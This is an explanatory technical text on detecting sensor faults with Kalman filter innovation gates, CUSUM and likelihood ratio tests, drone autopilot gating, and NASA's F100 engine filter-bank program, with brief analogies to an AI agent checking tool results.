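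These percentages depend on the noise being Gaussian. Willsky had good results with the normalised square on clearly non-Gaussian noise in electrocardiograms and freeway traffic, but he was using it to compare candidate models, where only the relative sizes of the scores matter. A gate's rate of wrong rejections depends on how often large errors occur, so the 1% figure can be much too low if real noise has more of them than a Gaussian distribution.

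### A wide gate when the prediction is uncertain

Because S includes P, the gate widens when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose monitoring has just begun and the initial temperature is a rough guess, with P = 8.25. Then S = 8.25 + 0.75 = 9, and the 99% gate accepts anything within 7.7 degrees of the prediction. The reading of 23.5 now scores 12.25/9 = 1.36 and passes. The chance of rejecting a 3.5-degree error falls from 82% to 8%.

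The gain also rises, to 8.25/9 = 0.92, so an uncertain filter accepts the bad reading of 23.5 and moves its estimate to 23.2. This is reasonable, since a rough guess of 20 degrees is no reason to prefer 20 to 23.5, but the gate therefore gives the least protection when the filter is uncertain and its estimate depends mostly on the sensor.

Willsky makes the same point about models. As S grows, the normalised squares shrink and a right model becomes harder to tell from a wrong one. He adds that nonlinearity has a similar effect. For a nonlinear plant, engineers use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the model at each step with a linear approximation around the current estimate. The errors of this approximation act like extra innovation variance.

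An AI agent that predicts a tool's result would likewise need to know how uncertain its prediction is. The people-search service's count was 5.7 times the correct one. Suppose an agent had predicted the correct count. If its predictions are typically off by a factor of three, the service's count is 1.6 standard deviations from the prediction on a logarithmic scale and passes a 99% gate. With a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the count is 4.3 standard deviations away and the gate rejects it.

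### When the filter rejects good readings

A filter's S can also be too small, usually because the engineer set Q or R too low or because the model is wrong. Engineers call such a filter overconfident. Its gate is too narrow, so it rejects readings from a healthy sensor.

The developer of a landing sensor for drones reports in a forum thread, *AC_PrecLand Outlier Rejection Query*, that many of the sensor's measurements failed the NIS test. When the drone was not rotating, the autopilot's code assumed a standard deviation of 1% of the height plus 2 centimetres, which is 12 centimetres at a height of 10 metres. The developer suspected that this formula did not suit the sensor, which worked differently from the usual cameras. If the real standard deviation at that height were 36 centimetres, a typical error would be three times the assumed standard deviation, and the filter would discard many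 correct readings.

Rejections caused by a wrong prediction are more dangerous because a rejected reading doesn't correct the prediction, so later readings can be rejected too. Suppose the tank's thermometer loses its connection for an hour, during which strong sunlight adds 0.6 degrees a minute. The water warms to 26 degrees, but the model omits the sunlight, so the prediction stays at 20. Without readings, P grows only to 0.098/(1 − 0.81) = 0.52, because heat loss in the model keeps shrinking old errors. When the thermometer returns with a correct reading of 26, S is 1.27 and the reading's score is 28, so the filter rejects it and makes no correction. Noise brings only about 3 in 1,000 such readings inside the gate, so the filter keeps rejecting nearly all of them while the strong sunlight lasts.

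A question in the forum thread *EKF2 Innovation Rejection* describes filter lockout on a drone. If GPS drops out for ten seconds and the predicted position drifts by more than five standard deviations, the filter will reject the valid GPS data that arrives afterwards.

One remedy is to let P grow until the gate is wide enough. In a perfectly insulated tank with the heater off, A = 1 and the prediction stays at 20.0. With Q = 0.0625, the filter again has P = 0.25 and S = 1 in normal operation. If the readings jump to 23.5 and stay there, each rejection adds 0.0625 to P, because no heat loss shrinks it. Leaving noise aside, the filter rejects 14 readings in a row. At the 15th, P has reached 1.125 and S has reached 1.875, so the score is 12.25/1.875 = 6.53, just inside the gate. The filter accepts this reading with a gain of 0.6, and the estimate jumps to 22.1.

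The filter has recovered if someone had poured hot water into the tank, but it has accepted a fault if the thermometer had developed a 3.5-degree bias. Both cases produce identical readings, so no setting of Q can allow the recovery without also allowing the fault. A larger Q only makes the filter accept the new readings sooner in either case.

Where the model keeps P from growing, as in the leaky tank, the engineer can raise Q or have the filter reset its estimate to the sensor's reading after a run of rejections. A reset carries the same risk as a growing P, but all at once. Spacecraft engineers also use underweighting, in which the filter makes smaller corrections than the equations give so that P does not shrink faster than the real errors.

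Checking the variances beforehand reduces the need for these remedies. Over a long healthy run, the NIS of a single reading should average 1. An average of 3 would mean the real innovation variance is three times the computed one. *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic* applies this type of test to an extended Kalman filter for NASA's Aqua and Aura satellites. It compares the prediction errors with the computed variances and uses the distribution of the scores to judge whether those variances are realistic.

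In a technical bulletin, NASA (2020) recommends that operators on the ground be able to override the gate, which it calls the residual-edit test. It also recommends that they be able to reset the variances, which widens the gate without changing the current estimate. The bulletin advises keeping a backup orbit prediction that no measurement has altered since the start, so that the filter can restart from it if bad readings corrupt the main estimate.

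### Gates in drone autopilots

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilot programs for drones, and both use extended Kalman filters with gates. The filter makes its prediction from the accelerometers and gyroscopes, which together form the inertial measurement unit (IMU), and tests the readings of other sensors, such as GPS, the barometer and the compass, against that prediction. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, written for an early version of its filter, explains that velocity and position errors become too large within a few seconds if the filter uses the IMU alone. It also warns that brief GPS errors can be large enough to crash the vehicle if the filter uses them.

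For each type of measurement, both programs record a test ratio that compares the innovation with the gate. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter rejects a measurement when this ratio is above 1, and values below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors.

The default gates are often wider than the 99% limit. PX4's *Parameter Reference* lists 3 standard deviations for the compass, the airspeed sensor and the camera that measures motion over the ground, and 5 for the range finder, which measures distance to the ground. PX4's *estimator::parameters Struct Reference*, which documents an older version of the code, lists 5 for the barometer and for GPS position and velocity, and 2.6 for the heading.

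The same older code assumes a standard deviation of 2 metres for the barometer. Even with a perfect prediction, the filter would reject the barometer's height only if it were wrong by more than 10 metres. At these settings the gate rejects only gross errors, and smaller ones enter the estimate, weighted by the gain.

The IMU has no gate of its own in this scheme. According to ArduPilot, bad IMU data can enlarge the innovations of all the other sensors at once, because every prediction depends on it. PX4's documentation lists vibration that corrupts the IMU data as the most common reason the height estimate drifts away from the GPS and barometer readings. The filter may then reject a correct barometer reading. The documentation suggests first improving the vibration damping, then doubling the gate of the main height sensor and raising the assumed accelerometer noise, which makes P grow faster.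 The last two changes make the filter more sensitive to errors in GPS vertical velocity and barometric pressure.

A user's report in *Things after EKF2 innovations fail* may describe a similar case. A drone repeatedly flew away from the position it was holding, each time after about two and a half minutes and just after its velocity and position checks had failed. The user assumed that the filter had dropped the IMU. A reply explained that the filter had rejected GPS, although the receiver's accuracy figures looked normal, and another pointed out that the filter's estimates of the accelerometer errors were diverging. That would be consistent with a bad prediction making the filter reject a good sensor, but the thread did not establish the cause. The drone ran an old version of PX4, and the user did not see the problem in a later one.

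PX4's rules for ending a lockout depend on what other sensors are available. When a drone flies up a slope at a constant height above the ground, its range finder measures no change while the accelerometers detect a climb, so the filter rejects the range finder's readings. If the range finder is the active source of height, the filter resets its height to the range finder's reading after five seconds of disagreement. If another height source is active, the filter marks the range finder as faulty and continues with the others.

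The user chooses between two modes for handling satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS). Automatic mode, the default, is designed for conditions where GNSS is generally reliable. After a long disagreement, it resets the position to the GNSS position if no other source of position is available. Dead-reckoning mode is designed for conditions where GNSS may be lost permanently, and it avoids resets while any other source of position or velocity remains.

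| GNSS data | Automatic mode | Dead-reckoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Resets to the wrong position, which may be dangerous | Rejects the data if they differ greatly from the estimate |
| Valid | Resets to the correct position | Uses the data if the estimate is close enough, otherwise labels them faulty |

Automatic mode can accept a false position, and dead-reckoning mode can keep rejecting a correct one after the estimate has drifted, so the choice depends on whether the operator expects GNSS or the prediction to fail first. Neither mode can detect faulty GNSS data when the drone starts up, because the filter has no estimate yet to compare the data with. The operator has to notice the wrong position on the map and correct it by hand.

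## Spike, bias, drift and stuck-at faults, and tests over many readings

A gate on single readings usually misses a bias as small as 1 degree in the tank's thermometer. To detect such a fault, engineers combine evidence from many readings. The best test depends on how the error develops over time, so they classify sensor faults by that pattern.

### Four shapes of error

In the formulas below, x is the true value and τ is the time the fault begins. The first three faults add to the usual measurement noise.

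A spike is a large error in a single reading:

y(τ) = x(τ) + a, and y(t) = x(t) at all other times

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) gives one cause of spikes, which is that the electronics wrongly encode an out-of-range value as an extreme number. Terms vary between papers. In *Tureis*, a paper on smart-home sensors, Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026) call a single wild reading an outlier and use "spike" only for a short run of them.

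A bias is a constant error that starts suddenly and stays:

y(t) = x(t) + b from time τ on

In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues attribute biases to wrong calibration or to physical changes in the sensor. For example, a temperature sensor reads low when its bond to the surface it measures weakens, because the sensor becomes cooler than the surface.

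A drift is an error that grows slowly, in the simplest case at a constant rate c:

y(t) = x(t) + c(t − τ) from time τ on

Long exposure to heat is a common cause of drift. It changes the composition of the metals in a thermocouple, and according to Balaban and colleagues it can shift a resistance thermometer's readings by several degrees a year.

A stuck-at fault freezes the reading at some value s:

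y(t) = s from time τ on

If a lead wire breaks, s may be zero, which is easy to notice, but Borhani and colleagues point out that s can also lie within the normal range. *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024) classes a constant output as a complete failure because the reading no longer contains any information about the true value.

The boundary between bias and drift depends on how long the record is. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that a bias in one recording can result from drift during earlier ones. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* uses the word "drift" for a constant offset across a whole window of readings.

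Sensors can also become noisier or develop a gain fault, which multiplies the true value by a wrong factor. Willsky describes a gain fault as a bias that varies with the measured quantity. For example, a thermometer that overstates the difference between a tank's temperature and room temperature by 10% reads 2 degrees too high when the tank is 20 degrees above room temperature, but is correct when the tank is at room temperature.

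Balaban and colleagues found few recorded cases of these faults and considered particular faults hard to produce on purpose, so they added simulated ones to data from a working aircraft actuator. Much of the evidence on detection methods comes from similar simulations, and simulated faults may follow the formulas more closely than real ones do.

### What each fault does to the innovations

The tank's Kalman filter has a gain of 0.25 and an innovation variance of 1. With the heater at 2 and the water 20 degrees above room temperature, the four faults change the filter's average innovation as follows.

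| Fault | Average innovation | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Spike of 5 degrees | 5, then −1.1, −0.8, −0.5 if the filter uses the reading | Gate on a single reading |
| Bias of 1 degree | 1, 0.78, 0.62, settling at 0.31 | CUSUM or likelihood ratio |
| Drift of 0.1 degrees a minute | 0.5 after 10 minutes, 1.1 after 30, 2.1 after 60 | CUSUM or likelihood ratio |
| Stuck at 20 | 0 while the water stays at 20 | Check for too little variation |

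The negative values after the spike come from the false reading's effect on the estimate, which a gate prevents.

The filter absorbs about 70% of a lasting bias, as the observers did. It also absorbs most of a drift, but the remainder grows with the error. In a perfectly insulated tank, the innovation would stop growing at 0.4 degrees while the thermometer kept drifting.

A prediction that does not use the faulty sensor avoids this loss. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) describes tests on simulated faults that did not affect the forecast. The program tracked the mean and standard deviation of the residual. A bias moved the mean suddenly, a loss of precision raised only the standard deviation, and a complete failure changed both. A drift moved the mean so slowly that it could be mistaken for a natural change in the flow.

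### CUSUM

The simplest way to combine readings is to add up their deviations from the expected value. Positive and negative noise partly cancel, while a lasting shift adds the same amount every time. Bourazas (2026) explains in his course slides, *Statistical Process Control*, that a plain sum does not work as an alarm because its variance grows with every reading, so it wanders further and further from zero even on a healthy plant.

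E. S. Page's cumulative sum test of 1954, known as CUSUM, solves this with two changes:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, and S(t) is the running sum, not the innovation variance. The test subtracts an allowance k from each z before adding it, so the sum tends to fall while the plant is healthy. If the sum would become negative, the test resets it to zero. Without the reset, a long healthy period would build up a large negative sum that a new fault would first have to cancel. The test raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h. This sum detects upward shifts, and a second sum with −z in place of z detects downward ones. Engineers usually run both and call the pair a two-sided CUSUM.

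The allowance k determines which shifts the test detects best. For a target shift of δ standard deviations, the usual choice is k = δ/2, a reading that is equally likely with and without the shift. Higher readings are evidence for the shift and raise the sum, and lower ones reduce it. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that this choice gives the shortest average delay for a shift of size δ among all tests with the same average time between false alarms.

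An example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, uses 15 simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 5. Their true mean is 50 for the first seven and about 56.5 afterwards. None of the 15 is more than 3 standard deviations from 50, so a 3-sigma gate never raises an alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upward CUSUM is 0.14 after the seventh measurement. It then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, exceeding h and raising an alarm at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the shift.

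### Detection delay and false alarms

Any test detects faults sooner if the engineer lowers its limit, so a fair comparison has to fix the rate of false alarms. A healthy reading falls outside a 3-sigma gate with probability 0.0027, or one false alarm per 370 readings on average. A two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 has almost the same rate. The figures below are the average number of readings until an alarm. The gate figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and the CUSUM figures come from tables by the software company SAS.

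| Shift in standard deviations | 3-sigma gate | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A shift of half a standard deviation raises the chance that a reading falls outside the gate only from 0.27% to 0.64%, so it takes about 1/0.0064 ≈ 155 readings on average for one to fall outside. The CUSUM rises by an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per reading, so it needs roughly 8/0.25 = 32 readings to reach its limit. The exact figure is 29, mainly because the resets cancel some of the downward steps.

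With one reading a minute, both tests raise a false alarm about every six hours. The gate takes more than two and a half hours to detect the shift, and the CUSUM takes half an hour. In the tank's filter, a lasting shift of this size corresponds to a thermometer bias of 1.6 degrees. Both tests would detect that bias somewhat sooner than the table shows, because the first few innovations are larger than the later ones.

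The gate is faster for shifts of 3 standard deviations or more. It is a special case of CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, where a single reading above 3 raises an alarm. By the rule k = δ/2, this setting is best for shifts of 6 standard deviations. The gate therefore suits spikes, which a CUSUM with a high limit can miss because they last for only one reading. Many engineers run the two tests together.

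Raising h makes false alarms much rarer at a modest cost in delay. With k = 0.25, SAS lists these averages:

| Limit h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 125 | 21 |
| 8 | 368 | 29 |
| 10 | 1,036 | 37 |

Each increase of 2 in the test's threshold adds eight readings to the delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. A gate adds much more delay for a similar reduction in false alarms. To get one false alarm per 1,036 readings, the engineer would have to widen the gate to 3.3 standard deviations, which would raise the average delay for the same shift from 155 readings to about 380.

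A sensor that has just been repaired may still be faulty. Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 that the sum should then start at h/2 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4 when k = 0.5 and h = 5. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

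CUSUM also works on drifts, although no single value of k is ideal for an error that keeps growing. Suppose the tank's thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees a minute. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 raises an alarm after 24 minutes, when the thermometer is 2.4 degrees off. The average innovation is then 0.95, so a 3-sigma gate has a 2% chance of flagging the reading.

A drift starts at zero, so some delay in detecting it is unavoidable. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) reports a simulated drift of 2.5 °C over two days in a sensor in a building's heating and cooling system. A standard method, which compared each sample with the usual correlations between sensors, flagged 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples. Its output stayed above the detection threshold only in the last part of the second day. A modified method that used prior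 knowledge of the system detected the drift on the first day.

### When the innovations of a healthy plant are not independent

The delays and false alarm rates above assume that successive values of z are independent. Bourazas gives the example of a one-sided CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm per 200 readings. If each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, false alarms come every 38 readings. With a correlation of −0.5, they come every 743, and the test is also slower to detect real shifts.

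This is why engineers apply CUSUM to the innovations of a well-tuned Kalman filter, which are uncorrelated, rather than to raw temperatures. For any correlated data, Bourazas likewise recommends fitting a model to healthy readings and running the test on the model's prediction errors.

An error in the model can cause false alarms. If the model omits sunlight that warms the tank by 0.1 degrees a minute, the average innovation shifts by 0.31. The CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 would then raise an alarm after about an hour on average, even with no fault in the thermometer. The test adds up small persistent deviations whatever their cause, so it needs a more accurate model than a gate does. An engineer who can't improve the model can use a larger k, but the test will then miss small biases.

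### Estimating when a fault began and how large it is

In a CUSUM, k is set for a shift of a chosen size. The generalised likelihood ratio test, which Willsky and Jones developed in the 1970s, estimates the size from the data instead. It computes how much more probable the readings are if a fault occurred than if none did. The fault's start time and size are unknown, so the test uses the values that fit the readings best.

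It relies on the fact that each type of fault leaves a known pattern, or signature, in the innovations. For a fault of size 1 that began at time θ, let g(j) be its contribution to the innovation at time j, in standard deviations. A 1-degree bias in the tank's thermometer has the signature 1, 0.78, 0.62 and so on. For each possible θ, the computer works out two sums over the readings since then:

d = sum of g(j)z(j)

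a = sum of g(j)²

The quantity d measures how well the innovations match the signature. The quantity a depends only on the signature, so the engineer can calculate it in advance. The best estimate of the fault's size is d/a, and the score for that start time is d²/a. The computer picks the start time with the highest score and raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold.

The 15 quality-control measurements involve no filter, so g is 1 for every measurement after the shift, d is the sum of the deviations and a is the number of deviations. At the twelfth measurement, the start time with the highest score is the eighth measurement, which is correct. The five deviations since then add up to 8.27 standard deviations, so the score is 8.27²/5 = 13.7, compared with 12.8 for starting at the seventh and 11.8 for starting at the second. The estimated shift is 8.27/5 = 1.65 standard deviations,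 or 8.3 units, while the true shift is about 6.5 units. The standard error with five measurements is 2.2 units, so an error of this size is unsurprising.

CUSUM can estimate the same quantities more roughly. The usual rule puts the start of the fault just after the sum was last zero. In this example the sum was last zero at the first measurement, so the rule puts the start at the second, which is six measurements too early. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the shift over the same stretch as 5.2 units, which is too low because the average includes six healthy measurements.

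The quantity a also determines how precisely the engineer can estimate a fault's size from the readings, because the standard error of the estimate is 1/√a. For a bias in the tank's thermometer, a is 3.1 after ten readings and 7.9 after an hour, so the standard error falls from 0.57 to 0.36 degrees. In a perfectly insulated tank, the signature fades to zero and a never exceeds 2.3, so the standard error stays above 0.66 degrees however long the engineer waits.

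Comparing signatures can also help to identify the type of fault. Chow considers four types, namely a momentary or lasting error in a sensor and a momentary or lasting disturbance of the plant itself. In the tank, for each degree of error or warming, they include:

| Event | Signature |
|---|---|
| Spike in the thermometer | 1, −0.23, −0.15, −0.10 |
| Bias in the thermometer | 1, 0.78, 0.62, 0.52, settling at 0.31 |
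| Hot water poured into the tank | 1, 0.68, 0.46, 0.31, fading to 0 |

A spike, a bias and hot water all look the same in the first reading. The second reading begins to distinguish a spike from the other two, but telling a bias from hot water takes much longer. In the insulated tank, a bias and hot water remain indistinguishable.

The number of possible start times for a fault grows with every reading, so engineers usually search only a window of recent times. Chow reasons that the system should already have detected and corrected any older fault, while a very recent one has not yet produced enough data for a decision. A longer window collects more information but needs more computation.

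Searching many start times also gives noise more chances to produce a high score. For one fixed start time, the score of a healthy plant follows the same chi-squared distribution as a single NIS, and 1% of scores exceed 6.63. The highest of many such scores exceeds that value more often, so the threshold has to be higher. Willsky mentions the further precaution of requiring the score to stay above the threshold for some time before raising an alarm.

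In Willsky's experience, a test designed for biases often also detects gain faults, because any noticeable gain fault makes the actual readings differ systematically from the predicted ones. The alarm is then useful, but the estimated size of the "bias" is meaningless.

### Detecting a frozen reading

A thermometer stuck at 20.0 in a tank at 20 degrees produces innovations of zero, which pass every gate and leave a CUSUM for the mean at zero. The only sign of the fault is that the readings have no noise. Over ten healthy readings, the squared values of z add up to 10 on average and to less than 2.56 only 1% of the time, while over ten stuck readings they add up to 0.

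A simpler check counts identical readings in a row. If the tank's thermometer reports tenths of a degree, two successive healthy readings are equal about 3% of the time, so a long run of equal values is strong evidence of a fault. However, the check depends on there being enough noise to change the rounded reading. A very precise thermometer that rounds to whole degrees may correctly report 20 for hours.

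Balaban and colleagues describe a stuck sensor's output as a constant plus noise, which can come from the electronics behind the sensing element. If the tank's thermometer sticks at 20 but keeps all its usual noise, the innovation variance falls only from 1 to 0.82, and detecting such a small change takes many readings.

A version of CUSUM for the variance adds up z² minus an allowance instead of z − k. To detect a doubling of the noise's standard deviation, Bourazas's formula gives an allowance of 1.85. In a healthy sensor z² averages 1, so the sum falls. Once the noise doubles, z² averages 4 and the sum rises. A mirrored version detects a fall in variance, so it works well for stuck sensors.

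### Active diagnosis

A stuck thermometer gives a wrong reading only after the water temperature changes. Engineers can wait for a change or use active diagnosis, deliberately changing the plant's input to cause one.

Suppose the thermometer has frozen at exactly 20.0, and an engineer raises the heater setting from 2 to 3. The water starts to warm towards 30 degrees, and the filter predicts this. Its next five innovations are −1.0, −1.7, −2.1, −2.4 and −2.6. The fifth is just outside the 99% gate, and by then the water is about 4 degrees warmer than before. From then on the filter rejects the readings, so they no longer lower its prediction, and the gap between prediction and reading grows towards 10 degrees.

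The test does not prove that the thermometer is at fault. If the heater had not responded to the new setting, the water would have stayed at 20 and the average innovations would have been the same. But a working thermometer's readings would still show noise, which may be enough to tell the two faults apart.

Changing the input can also distinguish faults that look alike at one operating point. At 20 degrees, a constant bias of 2 degrees and a gain that is 10% too high give the same reading. At 30 degrees, the bias still adds 2 degrees, but the gain fault adds 3. On an aircraft, a deliberate command from the pilot or a small automatic movement of the control surfaces can provide this change in input.

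The equivalent test for a software tool is to change the request in a way that should change the result. The people-search service returned the same count with the malformed size filter as without it, much like a stuck thermometer whose reading stays the same after the heater setting is changed.

Sheikhi and colleagues consider active diagnosis most useful when noise is large compared with the fault's effect, or when the fault resembles an ordinary disturbance. The engineer usually starts with one model of the healthy plant and one for each possible fault, then looks for an input that makes the models predict clearly different outputs. If the noise has known limits, each model predicts a range of outputs, and an ideal input keeps these ranges from overlapping, so that the readings fit only one model. If the noise is random without firm limits, the engineer chooses an input that maximises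 a statistical measure of the distance between the predictions.

Finding the best input is difficult in both cases. Exact solutions exist only for a few simple problems, such as a linear plant with one input, one output and two candidate models. In general, the search can stop at an input that is better than all similar ones but far from the best overall. The method for noise with known limits also needs a lot of computation, so some researchers do part of it before the plant starts running. The input must also keep the plant within safe limits. This may require a smaller change to the heater, which would take longer to reveal the frozen thermometer or might not reveal it.

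## Finding the faulty sensor and continuing without it: tests on a jet engine

An alarm from a gate or a CUSUM means only that the readings and the model disagree. To identify the bad sensor so that the control system can stop using it, engineers compute several residuals that respond differently to each fault.

### Residuals that each leave out one sensor

Suppose the heated tank has three sensors. A thermometer in the water reads 20 degrees above room temperature when the heater is at 2. A meter on the heater measures the heat it supplies, so it reads 2. A second thermometer sits on the tank's outer wall, where the excess temperature is half that of the water, so it reads 10. Call the three readings y₁, y₂ and y₃. Once the temperatures have settled, three residuals should be zero:

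r₁ = y₃ − 5y₂ (leaves out the water thermometer)

r₂ = y₁ − 2y₃ (leaves out the heat meter)

r₃ = y₁ − 10y₂ (leaves out the wall thermometer)

| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water thermometer reads 1 degree too high | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heat meter reads 0.1 too high | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wall thermometer reads 1 degree too high | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Damaged insulation cools the water by 1 degree | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

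When a sensor is faulty, only the residual that does not use it stays at zero. The pattern of residuals across a row is the fault's signature, which identifies the sensor.

The damaged insulation has the same signature as the heat meter fault. With the insulation damaged, the readings are 19, 2 and 9.5. An intact tank with the heater at 1.9 and a meter that reads 0.1 too high would give the same three numbers, so no calculation on them can separate the two faults. The engineer needs another measurement, such as one from a second heat meter. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis* calls the ability to tell faults apart "isolability" and notes that it depends largely on the plant itself.

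Two simultaneous sensor faults are also ambiguous here. The engineer can see that something is wrong but can't tell which two sensors are faulty, because any pair of sensor faults can produce any values of r₁ and r₂. The third residual adds no information, since r₃ = 2r₁ + r₂.

The signs and sizes of the residuals also help identify the faulty sensor. On a graph with r₁ and r₂ as axes, every error of the water thermometer gives a point on one line through the origin, and every error of the wall thermometer gives a point on another. Beard's detection filters use such fixed directions in plants that change over time. Merrill describes a doctoral thesis by Meserole that applied them to 15 components of a simulated jet engine. In steady running, the filter could isolate sensor faults as small as 2%, but faults in the compressor and fan vanes had to reach 10 to 30% before it could isolate them.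 When the engine was changing speed, these minimum sizes rose to 5 to 10% for sensors and 20 to 60% for vanes.

### One filter for each hypothesis

Zero-or-nonzero patterns are unreliable for small faults. With an alarm limit of 0.8 on each residual, the heat meter's error of 0.1 triggers r₃ but not r₁, and this pattern matches none of the faults in the table. A better method is to measure how well each possible explanation fits all the readings together.

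Each hypothesis that a particular sensor is faulty has its own filter, which leaves that sensor out. One more filter uses every sensor and represents the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Engineers call the set a filter bank. For each filter, the computer divides every residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. This weighted sum of squared residuals (WSSR) is small when the hypothesis fits the measurements.

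Suppose each sensor's typical error in the tank corresponds to a quarter of a degree of water temperature. When the heat meter reads 2.1, the three sensors imply water temperatures of 20, 21 and 20 degrees. If we ignore noise, the four hypotheses score as follows.

| Hypothesis | Temperatures used | Best estimate | WSSR | Improvement over "no fault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 20, 21, 20 | 20.33 | 10.7 | |
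| Water thermometer faulty | 21, 20 | 20.5 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Heat meter faulty | 20, 20 | 20 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Wall thermometer faulty | 20, 21 | 20.5 | 8 | 2.7 |

If the noise is Gaussian, the improvement serves as a log-likelihood ratio. The computer raises an alarm if the largest improvement exceeds a threshold. Every filter except the one without the heat meter uses the bad reading, which pulls its estimate away from the truth and makes even the good sensors appear slightly wrong.

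Merrill credits Wells and de Silva with the first use of such a bank on a turbine engine, a simulated turbojet with two measured outputs. One drawback he lists is that the method needs a different Kalman filter for every fault.

### Model errors look like faults

Suppose the tank's wall is really at 0.52 times the water's excess temperature, rather than the half that the model assumes. Healthy sensors then read 20, 2 and 10.4, and the residuals are 0.4, −0.8 and 0. A wall thermometer that read 0.4 degrees too high would give the same residuals. A low threshold would therefore cause a lasting false alarm about a healthy sensor, while a threshold high enough to prevent it would miss real faults of the same size. If the wall thermometer read 0.4 degrees too low, its error would cancel the model error, and all the residuals would be zero.

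Leininger found the same effect in a jet engine model. According to Merrill, the model's inaccuracies appeared as biases in the innovations. Leininger used a statistical test to estimate these biases and subtract them. The method worked in a simulation with deliberate 10% errors in the model's eigenvalues, but subtracting a lasting bias always risks removing evidence of a real fault.

Robust filters are designed to keep model errors out of the residual. Pattipati, Willsky and colleagues started from several possible versions of a model, each with a probability of being correct, and ranked the parity relations by how little this uncertainty affected them. They kept the most reliable relations, checked whether these could detect every fault and tell them apart, and added less reliable relations only where the first set was not enough.

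Such a design usually isolates faults less well. According to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, a system that separates faults well tends to tolerate model errors poorly, and vice versa, because the measurements contain limited redundancy. In the tank, r₃ does not depend on the doubtful wall temperature, so an engineer who kept only r₃ would avoid the false alarm. But the engineer could no longer tell a water thermometer fault from a heat meter fault, or detect a wall thermometer fault at all.

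Another approach bases the threshold on the model's uncertainty. Horak assumed limits on the errors in the model's parameters and computed the range of readings that a healthy engine could produce within those limits. A reading outside the range indicates a fault, and any narrower range could cause false alarms. Merrill reports good results for a simulated fan speed sensor, but only at one operating point and with small changes in fuel flow.

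### NASA's program for the F100 engine

NASA's Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation (ADIA) program designed a filter bank and tested it on a real engine, the F100 turbofan, which powers the F-15 fighter. *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures* (Merrill, DeLaat and Bruton, 1987) reports tests of the algorithm on a real-time simulation of the engine. *Full-scale Engine Demonstration of an Advanced Sensor Failure Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation* (Merrill, DeLaat and colleagues, 1987) then reports the first trials on the engine itself, in a test cell that reproduces the air conditions of different altitudes and speeds.

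The algorithm checked five sensors, which measured fan speed, compressor speed, burner pressure, exhaust nozzle pressure and fan turbine inlet temperature. It assumed that the readings of four other sensors, for conditions such as outside pressure and inlet temperature, were correct.

The engine behaves differently at each altitude, speed and power setting, so one linear model was not enough. The engineers derived linear models at 119 operating points (Merrill's count; the program's technical papers give 109) and fitted smooth functions to the models' coefficients. This produced a state-space model like those described earlier, with four state variables, but its matrices changed with the flight conditions.

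The program checked for hard (large) faults by comparing each residual with a fixed limit, such as 600 revolutions per minute (rpm) for fan speed. For soft (small) faults, it ran six Kalman filters, one that used all five sensors and five that each left out a different sensor. It smoothed each filter's weighted sum of squared residuals (WSSR) over about a tenth of a second and compared the largest likelihood ratio with a threshold.

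### A threshold that widens during transients

The model was much more accurate in steady running than during rapid changes in power. In the simulation tests, its estimate of exhaust nozzle pressure was off by an average of 1.8% in steady running. During a rapid acceleration from idle and back, at 10,000 feet and Mach 0.6, the error reached 12.6% with every sensor healthy. The smallest bias the final algorithm could detect in the nozzle pressure sensor near full power was 7.7%. A fixed threshold therefore had to be high enough for accelerations, which made it too high for the rest of the flight.

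The engineers replaced it with an adaptive threshold:

λ = λₛ(1 + q)

2(dq/dt) + q = M

The program compares the likelihood ratio with λ². λₛ is the constant threshold for steady running, and q temporarily raises it. M equals 4.5 while the control system signals a transient and zero otherwise, and time is in seconds. After two seconds of acceleration, q has risen to 2.8 and λ is 3.8 times its steady value. When the acceleration ends, q decays at the same rate.

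This allowed the engineers to cut λₛ to 40% of its original value. The squared threshold therefore fell to 16% of its original value, an 84% reduction that the program's papers round to 80%. Merrill describes this as an 80% improvement in steady-state detection performance, but WSSR grows with the square of a fault, so the smallest detectable fault should have shrunk by about 60%. Detection became weaker during transients, because the adaptive threshold is higher than the old fixed one from about 0.8 seconds into an acceleration. It stays higher for a second or two after a longer acceleration ends.

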